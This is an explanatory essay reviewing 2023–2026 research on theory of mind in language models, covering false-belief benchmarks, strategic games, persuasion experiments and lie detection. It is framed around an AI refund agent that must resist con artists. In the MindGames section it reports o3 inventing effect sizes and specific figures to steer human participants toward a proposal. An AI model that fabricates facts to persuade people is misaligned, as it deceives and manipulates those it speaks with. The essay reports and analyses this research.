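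You et al. then built a test, HopToM, from 100 invented interactions, each written both as a story and as a dialogue. It has 1,000 certified questions, which the researchers checked for full effective order, and 800 control questions that allow a shortcut. Respondents must give their own answers instead of choosing from a list.

When asked to reason step by step before answering, GPT-6 Sol got 59.4% of all 1,800 questions right and Claude Opus 5.5 got 59.1%. The researchers' own method, HopTrace, raised these scores to 71.2% and 70.4%. In HopTrace, the model reads the story once and records who saw or heard each event and who knew that they had. An ordinary computer program then looks up the answer in these records, so the higher scores don't show how well the model would reason by itself.

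Most of the difficulty is in the longer chains, but it starts early. On the certified questions about the stories, with 100 questions at each order, the two models scored as follows:

| Percentage correct | 1st order | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, step by step | 94 | 58 | 52 | 42 | 44 |
| GPT-6 Sol with HopTrace | 89 | 70 | 67 | 76 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, step by step | 93 | 59 | 56 | 49 | 41 |
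| Claude Opus 5.5 with HopTrace | 93 | 65 | 85 | 62 | 79 |

Second-order scores matter more than fifth-order scores for detecting cons. To catch Anne lying, Sally needs to work out what Anne wants her to believe, which takes two layers of reasoning, and hardly any fraud depends on five. Two of the strongest models available in autumn 2026 still missed about four in ten second-order questions after the researchers removed the shortcuts.

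These runs did not use extended thinking, a setting that lets a model reason at much greater length. With it on, four models averaged 60.5% on fourth-order questions and 57.9% on fifth-order questions, compared with 39.3% and 34.8% for step-by-step prompting. Longer reasoning evidently helps a great deal, but the models still got about two in five of the hardest questions wrong. Adding HopTrace to extended thinking raised the averages to 83.2% and 85.8%.

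People find these questions hard too. Twenty volunteers read three of the stories and got 58% of the certified first-order questions right, 32% of the second-order ones and about 9% of the two hardest kinds combined. They couldn't look back at the text, so comparing their scores with the models' isn't fair, and many of their errors may have been failures of memory.

The answer format can also change scores a lot. When You and colleagues offered seven possible answers to each question, Claude Opus 5.5, answering without step-by-step reasoning, rose from 34% to 92%. GPT-6 Sol barely changed, from 55% to 58%. A list of options gives hints and lets a model rule out wrong answers, but a model talking to a stranger on the phone has no such list.

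### Games that need a model of the other player

In all of these tests, the model reads about other people but has no stake in what they do and never interacts with them. Two studies from the summer of 2026 had models take part in the situations themselves.

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) used a coordination game in which two players, each assigned a profession, see the same four words and have to choose the same one without communicating. Game theorists call an answer that both players can expect each other to pick a Schelling point, and in this game it depends on what each player knows.

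Suppose one player is a chef and the other a gardener, and the words are "oven", "spade", "herbs" and "house". If both know each other's profession, "herbs" is the sensible choice because it suits both. If the chef knows the gardener's profession but not vice versa, they should choose "spade", since the gardener has no reason to think of cooking. If neither knows the other's profession, each should ignore their own and choose the common word, "house". The instructions tell both players exactly who knows what.

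Rocca and colleagues ran 90 games with each of 14 models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word in nearly every game when at least one player knew the other's profession. When neither did, it struggled unless the prompt told it to consider what its partner knew. Most of the other models did poorly. When only one player knew the other's profession, they usually reached the expected word in 20 to 30% of games, often because that player did not account for what the partner didn't know. When neither player knew, they typically erred by choosing a word connected with their own profession, as if the other player knew what it was.

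The result is weak evidence about the strongest systems in general, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only large frontier model in the study and most of the others were small enough to run on modest hardware. The study also used only ten sets of professions and words. Still, the models' most common mistake was to treat something they knew privately as something everybody knew, which is a familiar error in the false-belief literature.

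*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 251 people in two competitive games. "Mentalization" here means inferring what others believe and intend in order to guide one's own choices. In the inspection game, the player was an employee who decided in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while an employer decided whether to inspect. The employer was a computer program designed to predict how the player expected it to behave, so players who stuck to one habit did badly.

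GPT-5 did about as well as people, averaging a payoff of 0.53 a round to their 0.55. DeepSeek's chat model got 0.36, mainly because it shirked almost every time, whatever the employer did. GPT-4.1 played similarly and got 0.37. When GPT-4.1 had to predict the employer's move before choosing its own, its payoff rose to 0.56, about the same as people's. DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash also improved with this step but still scored below people.

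The second game was rock-paper-scissors, with letters replacing the usual names because models are biased towards some of them. The opponents were three programs that differed in how deeply they reasoned about the player. GPT-5 clearly outperformed people, and it did better against more sophisticated opponents, while people did slightly worse. Sohail and colleagues fitted mathematical models of decision-making to the choices and concluded that GPT-5 adjusted its depth of reasoning to each opponent.

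This is good evidence that a model can use its reading of an opponent to decide what to do, at least over dozens of rounds with immediate feedback. But each opponent was a program with fixed rules and a known aim, and it never spoke to the player. The data are from August to October 2025, so newer models may well do better.

### Skills that the tests leave out

By late 2026 the best models had nearly solved the ordinary false-belief task and most of the altered versions that GPT-3.5 had failed. They still made mistakes when they had to picture a scene or keep track of what each of several people knew. Researchers also disagree about whether the models' good scores reflect an understanding of people. Even a model with perfect scores would have shown only some of the skills needed to resist a con.

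The biggest gap in the tests concerns whether to believe what other people say. The narrator is honest in the Sally-Anne task and in the other test stories. The models that de Haan and colleagues tested got full marks on stories about lies and white lies, but the stories included the facts. In Ullman's story about the helpful friend, the model is even told that Sam believes her friend, but isn't asked whether she should. HopToM includes deception and mistaken reports, but You and colleagues acknowledge that their approach leaves out degrees of trust, as well as beliefs that have to be inferred from indirect cues. Only such cues could have exposed the caller who posed as a branch manager.

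Motives are also easy to work out in the tests. In rock-paper-scissors, each player knows from the rules what the other wants, and a story usually makes its characters' aims plain. A con artist hides their aim and may take a long time over the con, as Katherine Long did with the Journal's vending machine. A test story is seldom longer than a page, and the reader is meant to trust every sentence equally.

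Finally, a test prompts the model to think about other minds, if only by asking what someone believes. Small reminders of this kind had large effects in the games. Gemini 3.1 Pro needed one when neither player knew the other's profession, and GPT-4.1 went from losing badly to matching people once it had to predict the employer's move. A caller seeking a refund she isn't owed will not remind the agent to think about her motives.

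## Do good test scores show that a model understands people?

A person's good score on one theory-of-mind test is some evidence of a wider ability, which is why psychologists can learn something about a child from a short story about a marble. Researchers disagree about whether the same is true of language models, whose good scores might come from understanding people or from something much narrower.

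### The Clever Hans argument

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues from his owner. In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023), Shapira, Levy and colleagues suspected that language models pass theory-of-mind tests in a similar way, by using features of the text that happen to correlate with the right answer.

The main character in Kosinski's stories always had a false belief, so a program that always gave the answer matching a false belief would have got full marks without any notion of what a belief is. Shapira and Levy's team therefore added stories in which the character is right, along with altered versions like Ullman's. On the original stories about a moved object, GPT-4 answered 97.5% of the belief questions correctly. It got none right when the containers were transparent or when the object ended up on top of a container instead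 of inside it. An older OpenAI model, davinci-002, scored 67% and 71% on those two alterations.

If GPT-4 had simply become better at working out beliefs, it should have improved on the altered stories too. It seems instead to have learned the usual plot so well that it applied it where it didn't fit. (The samples are small, with only 73 examples about moved objects across all the versions.)

Put as an argument, the case goes like this:

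1. A model that answers by working out what a character believes should not do worse when a change makes the belief easier to work out.
2. Such changes make models do much worse.
3. So the models were not reliably working out beliefs in the original stories either, and their scores say little about how they will deal with people.

This argument was strong against GPT-4 in 2023 but is weaker against the reasoning models that de Haan and colleagues tested. Those models got most of the altered stories right and consistently failed only where they had to picture a scene. Shapira and Levy's team also claimed more than their evidence supports when they wrote that a model that fails even one theory-of-mind task doesn't have theory of mind in general. By that standard many people don't have it, since the people in Strachan and colleagues' study failed on half of the alterations.

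Some models still take shortcuts, though. In Rocca and colleagues' word-matching game, two players who know each other's professions can succeed by picking the word that suits both professions, without considering what anybody believes. The models' written reasoning shows that some did this. The shortcut was more common among models that did poorly overall, which suggests that it stopped working when the players knew different things.

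### Competence and performance

Defenders of the models can distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a given occasion. For example, a tired accountant who gets a sum wrong still knows how to add.

Language models often fail theory of mind tests for reasons other than a lack of theory of mind. Pi and colleagues traced many errors on the altered stories to missing knowledge about transparent containers. GPT-4 failed the faux pas test because it was too cautious to commit to an answer. Even Shapira and Levy's team offer similar explanations. People seldom write down the obvious, so training data probably contains few stories in which someone looks at a bag and correctly believes what is in it. Training to be helpful may also lead a model to treat every detail as relevant, including a label that the character can't read.

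People also take shortcuts. They often assume that others share their knowledge, a bias called the curse of knowledge. We don't conclude from this that people lack a theory of mind, so it seems unfair to conclude that about a model that makes similar mistakes.

This defence gives a valid reason not to infer a missing ability from a failure, but it doesn't show that the model has the ability. Used carelessly, it also makes the claim that the model has the ability impossible to test, because one can blame any wrong answer on performance.

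Some researchers look for positive evidence inside the models. Keller and Eisenmann think the argument that a program trained to predict text merely memorises patterns rests on misconceptions about optimisation. They cite studies that found circuits supporting multi-step symbolic reasoning and artificial neurons responding to specific concepts. To make the same case for theory of mind, a study has to find activity inside the model that tracks what a character believes, even when the belief is false. It then has to change that activity and check whether the model's answers change to match, because otherwise the activity might be a by-product that doesn't affect the answers.

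A result like that is good evidence against the Clever Hans argument. But it concerns only answers to questions about beliefs, so it doesn't show whether the same information affects what a model does when nobody asks about beliefs.

### Predicting people and adapting to them

A model can predict what someone will do and then fail to act on that prediction. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that most theory-of-mind benchmarks are broken because they can't detect this. They distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict others' behaviour, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to theirs. We assume that people who can predict someone's behaviour will use the prediction. Riemer and colleagues argue that we can't assume this of language models, so a test of prediction alone is weak evidence of how a model will act.

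Their example is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays rock a hundred times in a row. Anyone who notices should play paper. A win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Riemer and colleagues measure how much a player loses by not playing the best reply. If *r*\* is the score of the best reply in a round and *r* is the player's actual score, the average regret over *T* rounds is

(1/*T*) Σ (*r*\* − *r*).

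Always playing paper scores 1 a round and has a regret of 0. Choosing evenly among the three moves scores 0 on average, so its regret is 1.

The researchers had models play against opponents who always made the same move. They also asked the models to predict the opponent's next move, and calculated what the regret would have been if the models had acted on those predictions. For comparison, they ran a simple program that keeps a table of past moves and results.

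| | Correct predictions | Regret if it had used them | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table-keeping program | 97% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama 2 70B | 97% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 97% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 64% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

Llama 2 predicted its opponent's moves almost perfectly, but its own moves didn't reflect those predictions. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the "knowing-doing gap". The gap remained even when the prompt included the opponent's next move. Llama 3 70B then had a regret of 0.24, still worse than the simple program, which had to learn from experience.

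Llama 2's play can be defended, because choosing evenly among the moves is the game's Nash equilibrium, and in this game that means no opponent can exploit it. A designer who expects an agent to meet cheats might well prefer such a policy to one that tries to predict each opponent and sometimes gets it wrong. The rule about the cash drawer works in much the same way. Riemer and colleagues see some merit in this argument, but reply that agents mostly deal with people and programs that play imperfectly, and do worse by treating them as perfect players.

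The failure may also have little to do with understanding minds. Llama 3 did better, with a regret of 0.10, when the researchers told it the opponent's move, urged it to maximise its reward and left the table of payoffs out of the prompt. Riemer and colleagues attribute much of the trouble to long prompts, which a model could mishandle in any task.

By contrast, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, played slightly better than the table-keeping program but predicted its opponent much less accurately. But its regret rose to 0.91 against opponents that responded to its moves. Sohail and colleagues found that GPT-5 did better than people against more sophisticated programs in a version of the same game. So the best current models may not have the gap that Riemer and colleagues found in older ones, at least in simple games, though we still can't tell from a prediction score whether they do.

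Defenders can also point to *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2 played against one another in simulated nuclear crises and predicted their opponents' actions each turn. Claude's predictions were off by an average of 85 points on a scale where strategic nuclear war counts as 1,000, and it exploited the patterns it found. But the models were sometimes badly wrong when it mattered most. Their opponents were also language models, which may be easier for a model to predict than people are.

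### The mouldy Pringles

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests for a similar gap in everyday situations, which are closer to a conversation with a customer than rock-paper-scissors is. The test has 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three separate questions about each story.

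- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? She isn't, because nobody can see into a closed can of Pringles.
- Will she pay for the chips or report the mould? She will pay, because she doesn't know about it.
- Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable? It was, given what she knew.

The other two questions require no more knowledge of Mary's mind than the question about awareness does. Yet most models did far worse on them than on the awareness question. Guessing would score 50% on each kind of question.

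| Percentage correct | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96 | 50 | 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98 | 67 | 25 |
| GPT-5 | 99 | 64 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97 | 74 | 66 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 84 | 60 |

GPT-4o's 15% is much too low to be the result of guessing. The model must have judged people like Mary using facts that it had been given but they hadn't. Some of the judgement scores might be explained by ambiguity in the word "reasonable", since buying mouldy chips is a bad idea whether or not the buyer knows about the mould. But that doesn't explain why models predicted that she would report mould she couldn't see. Gu and colleagues also found that people answered the three kinds of question more consistently than the models did.

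Reasoning step by step helped only somewhat. In one story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. Its written reasoning mentioned the neighbour "knowing or suspecting" that there was a snake, but nothing in the story supports this.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores rose from 67% to 97% on behaviour and from 25% to 84% on judgement when the prompt included the model's own answer about awareness. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state barely changed its scores. GPT-4o also improved when reminded of its own answer, but still got only 42% of the judgement questions right.

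In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) tested whether three small open models had the competence but failed to use it. A reminder raised Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour score from 29% to 63%. Giving it a related question with the answer filled in raised that score to 66%, but lowered its judgement score from 26% to 14%. They conclude that models can do better than their ordinary answers suggest, but that this doesn't prove the models already had the knowledge, because a reminder may supply a step that the model couldn't have taken alone.

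Their models date from 2024 and 2025, and the newest large model that Gu and colleagues tested is GPT-5, so neither paper shows whether the gap persists in the strongest models of 2026. The scores that You and colleagues report for GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 don't show this either, because they come from direct questions about beliefs.

### Does a better score make a better partner?

If theory-of-mind tests measured something useful in conversation, raising a model's score should make it better to talk to. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*. They prompted the models either to anticipate the user's needs or to take the user's perspective. They also trained both models on theory-of-mind stories with worked answers, and trained a version of Llama with reinforcement learning, which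 rewards correct answers.

None of this significantly improved results when the models helped simulated users with exam questions, code or documents. GPT-4o's accuracy on the exam questions was 83.2% before and between 82.6% and 83.4% afterwards. But in one set of counselling conversations, both prompts raised GPT-4o's average rating from 7.37 to 7.58, a small but statistically significant gain.

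Gong and colleagues then asked 100 people to discuss a personal problem, such as a crisis at work, over three rounds and rank anonymous replies from the different versions. The participants showed no significant preference for the enhanced versions.

Most of the methods barely raised the test scores, so it isn't surprising that they changed little else. The perspective-taking prompt even lowered both models' scores on one of the two tests. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, raised Llama's score on that test from 61% to 81%, yet the resulting model did slightly worse than the original on exam questions and in one set of counselling conversations, and people ranked it first least often. It was trained on stories like those in the test, so it may have learned how to answer questions about stories but little about people.

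None of the simulated users or volunteers had a reason to cheat the model. In the counselling ratings, a model scored higher for qualities such as empathy, listening and open-mindedness, which can also make a target easier to con.

### What an agent needs when someone lies to it

Suppose the restaurant's refund agent can explain, when asked, that a caller who wants money has a reason to lie about who she is. People will disagree about whether the agent understands her motives or has only learned to repeat what people write about fraud. In either case, the explanation protects the restaurant only if it affects the agent's decision to pay.

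The doubter could be right about the agent and the restaurant could still be safe, provided that the patterns it has learned make it stop and check at the right moments. The defender could also be right, and the agent could pay the caller anyway. What counts is whether the agent uses what it knows about other minds in its own decisions without a prompt to do so. (Using that knowledge to change what others believe, which is planning theory of mind, is a further skill.)

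The SimpleToM results suggest a partial remedy: before every payment, have the agent answer a specific question about the caller's motives, then remind it of that answer when it decides whether to pay. This is much easier in a test than on the phone. In the Pringles story, the model is told about the mould and only has to account for Mary not knowing about it. On the phone, only the caller knows the truth, so the agent may wrongly judge her motives to be honest, and reminding it of that judgment would make the payment more likely.

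## How can models persuade people so well, and does that require understanding them?

Persuasion seems to require the social understanding that AI is commonly thought to lack. Someone selling a car, for example, does better if they know whether the buyer wants speed or boot space. Developmental psychologists have used children's skill at choosing arguments to suit a listener as a sign of theory of mind, as Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) note in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*. If language models can change people's minds better than other people can, it seems odd to call the models socially inept.

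### Debate champions and canvassers

AI models can persuade people well, at least by text. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI model trying to persuade them, then rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

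The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and could win up to £1,000. The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

| Persuader | Shift in agreement compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
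| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which could be due to chance.

The fourth experiment used real money. Participants talked either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. Each participant could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7p and Claude by about 21p.

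Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The participants were also paid volunteers reading typed messages, a format that suits a language model better than a canvasser, who can't use facial expressions or tone of voice in text.

Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues had already reported in 2025 that a language model out-persuaded people who were paid to persuade. Those people were online workers with no special skill, so the debaters and canvassers are a much harder test.

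### Many claims, quickly

The AI's biggest advantage was that it wrote longer replies much faster, which had little to do with social sense. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI's replies about as short and slow as the debaters', its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

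The researchers think the reason is the number of factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, and the slowed-down one made about 12. Across the human and AI groups, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. This is a correlation over 13 groups, so it can't prove that the claims caused the persuasion, but it fits the slowdown result well.

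Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up. In 71% of their conversations, the human persuaders reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the rest.

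An earlier and larger study found much the same. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, using one of eight randomly assigned strategies. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two strategies that draw on the listener's outlook did worse than that basic instruction: moral reframing, which ties the argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and shared experience.

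The researchers also gave the models information about the person they were talking to. The simplest version included only the person's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and other versions added details such as age, gender and party. This personalisation added 0.43 points on average and never more than one point.

If models persuaded people mainly by understanding them, we would expect this information about them to help much more than it does. This evidence isn't decisive, because a model can also learn about someone as they talk. Conversations with a model were 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by a model. This may be because the models answered people's actual objections, or because a conversation has room for more facts.

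Even at human speed, the AI did as well as coached debaters who had prepared for weeks. Any feel for an audience that the debaters had gave them no measurable advantage over the AI.

### A game that stock arguments can't win

None of these trials can show whether a model persuades by working out what somebody believes and wants, because it might persuade as well with a large supply of good arguments. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two explanations in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*. Planning theory of mind, an idea they take from Mark Ho and colleagues, means using a model of someone's mind to choose actions that will change what that person believes or does. For example, predicting that Sally will look in the basket takes theory of mind, while getting her to look in the box also takes planning.

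In the game MindGames, a persuader and a target discuss three proposals on a topic such as AI policy. Each proposal raises, lowers or leaves unchanged each of three things, for example the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects and wants the target to choose a particular proposal. The target knows only five of them and has its own preferences.

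This small game follows the same rules. The persuader wants A. The target likes safety, speed and trust equally, so each increase adds 1 point and each decrease subtracts 1. Effects the target doesn't know count as 0, and asterisks mark the four it doesn't know at the start.

| Proposal | Safety | Speed | Trust | Score at the start | Score after two disclosures | Score with all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
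| A | 0 | +1* | 0 | 0 | **1** | 1 |
| B | 0 | +1* | +1* | 0 | 0 | **2** |
| C | −1* | +1 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 |

The target starts out preferring C. To win, the persuader has to reveal that A increases speed and that C reduces safety. Revealing only one of these facts produces a tie, and in a tie the target keeps its earlier choice. But a persuader who reveals everything loses, because the target then picks B. If the target disliked speed, revealing that A increases it would count against A. The persuader therefore has to know what the target likes before deciding what to say.

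The persuader can see what the target knows and values in the revealed version of the game, but has to ask in the hidden version.

Someone who states facts at random will rarely win. Of the nine facts, the persuader needs two, must avoid two others, and can safely mention the remaining five. After *n* random draws, with repeats allowed, the chance of winning is

*P* = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

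The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts. The second is the chance of mentioning both necessary facts, given that no harmful one came up. Their product peaks at 7.5%, with six draws.

### Three kinds of target

Moore and colleagues had people and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 play the persuader in three experiments. In the first, the target was a simple program that answered questions truthfully, offered no other information, accepted every fact it was given and picked whichever proposal scored best. In the second, the targets were people who had to act on likes and dislikes the researchers assigned them. In the third, the targets were people who acted on their own opinions, which the researchers had estimated from a survey.

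| Percentage of games won | People, hidden | o3, hidden | People, revealed | o3, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational program | 29 | 6 | 22 | 65 |
| People with assigned values | 34 | 51 | 35 | 66 |
| People with their own values | 37 | 43 | 54 | 94 |

Against the program, o3 was excellent when it was shown what the target knew and wanted, and no better than chance when it had to find out. People won only 29% of the games in which this information was hidden, but that was well above chance. In those games, people also asked more questions about this information (an average of 6.1, compared with 4.7 for o3) and disclosed fewer facts (2.5, compared with 5.3).

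In one hidden game, o3 opened by praising proposal A for speeding up language models and raising public trust. It did not ask until its fourth message whether the target wanted those things, and the target disliked both. The model then made up sizes for the effects so that A would come out ahead. The invented sizes made no difference to the program, which counts only whether something goes up or down.

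With human targets, o3 did better than the human persuaders in every comparison, though the difference was statistically significant only in the revealed games. In the hidden games with assigned values, it asked people only 0.4 questions a game, about a tenth as many as it had asked the program.

o3 won partly because human targets made persuasion easier. They might ask which option was best for the environment, which revealed what they cared about. They could also choose the persuader's proposal as a favour when two options looked equally good, while the program kept its first choice. Moore and colleagues calculated what the program would have chosen after hearing the same disclosures as the human targets. In the hidden games with assigned values, it would have picked the persuader's proposal only 2% of the time, whether the persuader was a person or o3.

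Judged by the values they had been assigned, these targets almost never chose worse than the program would have, and in 19% of games they chose better, so they weren't exactly victims. The third experiment looks more like deception. In it, o3 told one participant that a proposal's turbines would raise local biodiversity by more than 20%, and that a 2% royalty would go to town budgets. It had made these details up, since the game specified only whether each proposal would raise or lower things like ocean health and local income.

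### What o3's failure proves

Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 showed no evidence of planning theory of mind and persuaded people well without it. They think o3 relies on associations between situations and arguments, whereas people can also reason about how beliefs and desires cause behaviour.

The second half of the conclusion, that o3 can persuade without inquiring much into the other person's mind, has good support. I put less weight on a deep difference between its mind and ours. Once o3 knew what a target valued, it could clearly work out which facts would move them, because it won 65% of those games to people's 22%. But it failed to find out those values for itself. The researchers list other possible reasons for this, including weak planning over several steps and the strangeness of a partner who never volunteers anything, since a language model has learned mostly from conversations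 in which people cooperate.

In the third experiment's hidden games, people asked human targets only 1.3 questions a game, far fewer than they had asked the program. Apparently people too can persuade each other without finding out much about what the other person knows and wants.

The experiments with human targets are also small. The researchers excluded any game in which the target's first choice didn't match the assigned or estimated values, which removed more than half of the games in the third experiment. The 94% in the table comes from just 18 games. The model still outperformed people in the revealed games when the researchers put the excluded games back.

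Finally, o3 dates from April 2025, and OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the games with 2026 models, which may well have learned to ask questions first. The earlier o1-preview showed the same pattern as o3, scoring 78% in the revealed games and no better than chance in the hidden ones, so o3's stronger reasoning had not solved the problem.

### Changing beliefs without talking

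The closest thing to an update is *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, June 2026), which removes conversation altogether. It reverses the Sally-Anne task by having the model arrange events so that Sally ends up with a particular belief, rather than read the story and say what she believes.

For example, the goal might be that Olivia is in the cafeteria and believes the laptop is in the break room, when it is really in reception. The solution is to bring Olivia and the laptop into the break room, send Olivia to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception. Harder tasks involve beliefs about beliefs, or combine up to three such goals. Each of the 600 tasks also had a question version, in which the model read a finished story and answered questions about who believed what. At least one false belief was required in 440 of the tasks.

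| Percentage of false-belief tasks passed | By acting | By answering questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80 | 77 |
| People | 55 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48 | 81 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36 | 81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 | 84 |

Two older and smaller Claude models passed almost none of the tasks by acting. The stronger Claude models and Gemini could usually say what a character believed but often couldn't bring that belief about, a gap between answering and acting similar to the one in the SimpleToM stories about mouldy Pringles. GPT-5 had no such gap, and even passed 74 tasks by acting after failing the question version of the same task.

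The comparison with people is rougher because the 40 participants were online volunteers who had passed two practice tasks, and they dragged pictures around a screen while the models worked in text. GPT-5's results also varied more than the participants' when the setting of the same puzzle changed, such as from a hotel to a wedding reception. Slater and colleagues take this as a possible sign that the model relies more on associations between words.

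GPT-5's success doesn't necessarily mean that the weakness Moore's team found in o3 has gone, because the tasks are more like the revealed games than the hidden ones. The characters have no wishes of their own, go wherever the model sends them, and believe whatever they see, and the model has nothing to ask them. GPT-5 showed that it can plan several steps ahead to give someone a false belief when it already knows how that person's beliefs work. The study didn't test whether GPT-5 would find out what an unfamiliar person believes before acting.

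### From persuading to resisting

The persuasion trials do refute one version of the common view, that capable AI will be clumsy or unconvincing in conversation. In those trials, a system beat professional canvassers at raising money.

A persuader has a much easier job than the target of a con, because it starts with a set aim, can choose which facts to bring up, and doesn't need to decide whether the other person is telling the truth. A model's ability to write 37 claims in a few minutes doesn't help it judge whether a stranger's claim is false. Skill at a task is also different from vigilance about other people's motives.

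Nobody in these trials tried to con the AI either. Participants could disagree with it, but they had no reason to mislead it and nothing to gain by changing its mind. The model also had instructions to defend one position throughout, but a shopkeeping agent has to be willing to change its mind, since some customers who ask for a refund deserve one.

One finding does bear on resistance to manipulation. With the rational program, o3 explained first and asked questions later, and with people it asked hardly any questions. A restaurant agent with this habit might fluently explain the refund policy to a caller without ever asking for her order number. This evidence is only suggestive, because o3 was told to persuade, not to check anything.

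A perfect score at MindGames wouldn't show that a model can resist manipulation either. The program in the first experiment answers every question truthfully, so a persuader who asks the right questions can rely on the answers. The refund agent could ask the right questions and still be lied to every time.

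## Can models tell when someone is lying or has a motive to mislead?

Suppose the caller has answered every question the refund agent should ask. The agent must now decide what to believe from a few dozen sentences, some of which may be false. Psychologists have studied for decades how people make such judgments, and several have now given the same material to language models.

### How to score a lie detector

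Researchers collect statements that they know to be true or false and ask a judge to label each one. The share of correct labels can be a very misleading score. If 70 statements are true and 30 are false, a judge who believes everything scores 70% but catches no lies. A judge who recognises 60% of the truths and 60% of the lies scores only 60%, but she is more useful for guarding against deception because she catches 18 of the 30 lies.

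Most experiments use equal numbers of truths and lies, so a judge who believes everything scores 50% overall. Researchers therefore report accuracy on truths and accuracy on lies separately, along with truth bias, the tendency to judge statements true more often than they are. In these experiments, a judge who calls more than half of the statements true has a truth bias.

### Belief by default

Markowitz and Hancock (2024), in *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, had people and early chatbots make nearly 1,000 judgements about whether statements were true or lies. People were right 50 to 53% of the time, close to guessing. They called 59 to 64% of the statements true, while the models called 67 to 99% of them true.

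The wording of the prompt greatly affected how many lies the early chatbots caught. In *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025) report that they caught about 1% when asked neutrally whether the writer was lying, 5% when the prompt mentioned that the text might be deceptive, and 45% when it said that half of the texts were deceptive.

Barkett and colleagues then repeated the test on eight newer models with 200 hotel reviews, half of them deceptive. The table shows results for six of these models, averaged over the same three kinds of prompt. The last column is *d′*, the sensitivity measure that Basta and colleagues used to study models giving way to users. Here it compares the share of truthful reviews a model judged truthful with the share of deceptive reviews it judged truthful, and zero means the model can't tell the two apart.

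| | Truths recognised | Lies caught | Overall accuracy | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (reasoning) | 74% | 65% | 70% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 16% | 57% | 1.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 59% | 69% | 64% | 0.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 76% | 42% | 59% | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 85% | 28% | 57% | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58% | 47% | 52% | 0.1 |

GPT-4.1 looks hopeless beside o3, since it let five lies in six through. But it hardly ever accused anyone. In 600 judgements it called 55 reviews lies, and 49 of those really were. Its *d′* is about the same as o3's, which suggests that the two models could tell lies from truths about equally well and differed mainly in how much evidence they needed before calling someone a liar. (The near-tie is rough, because it depends on GPT-4.1 having wrongly accused only six honest reviewers.)

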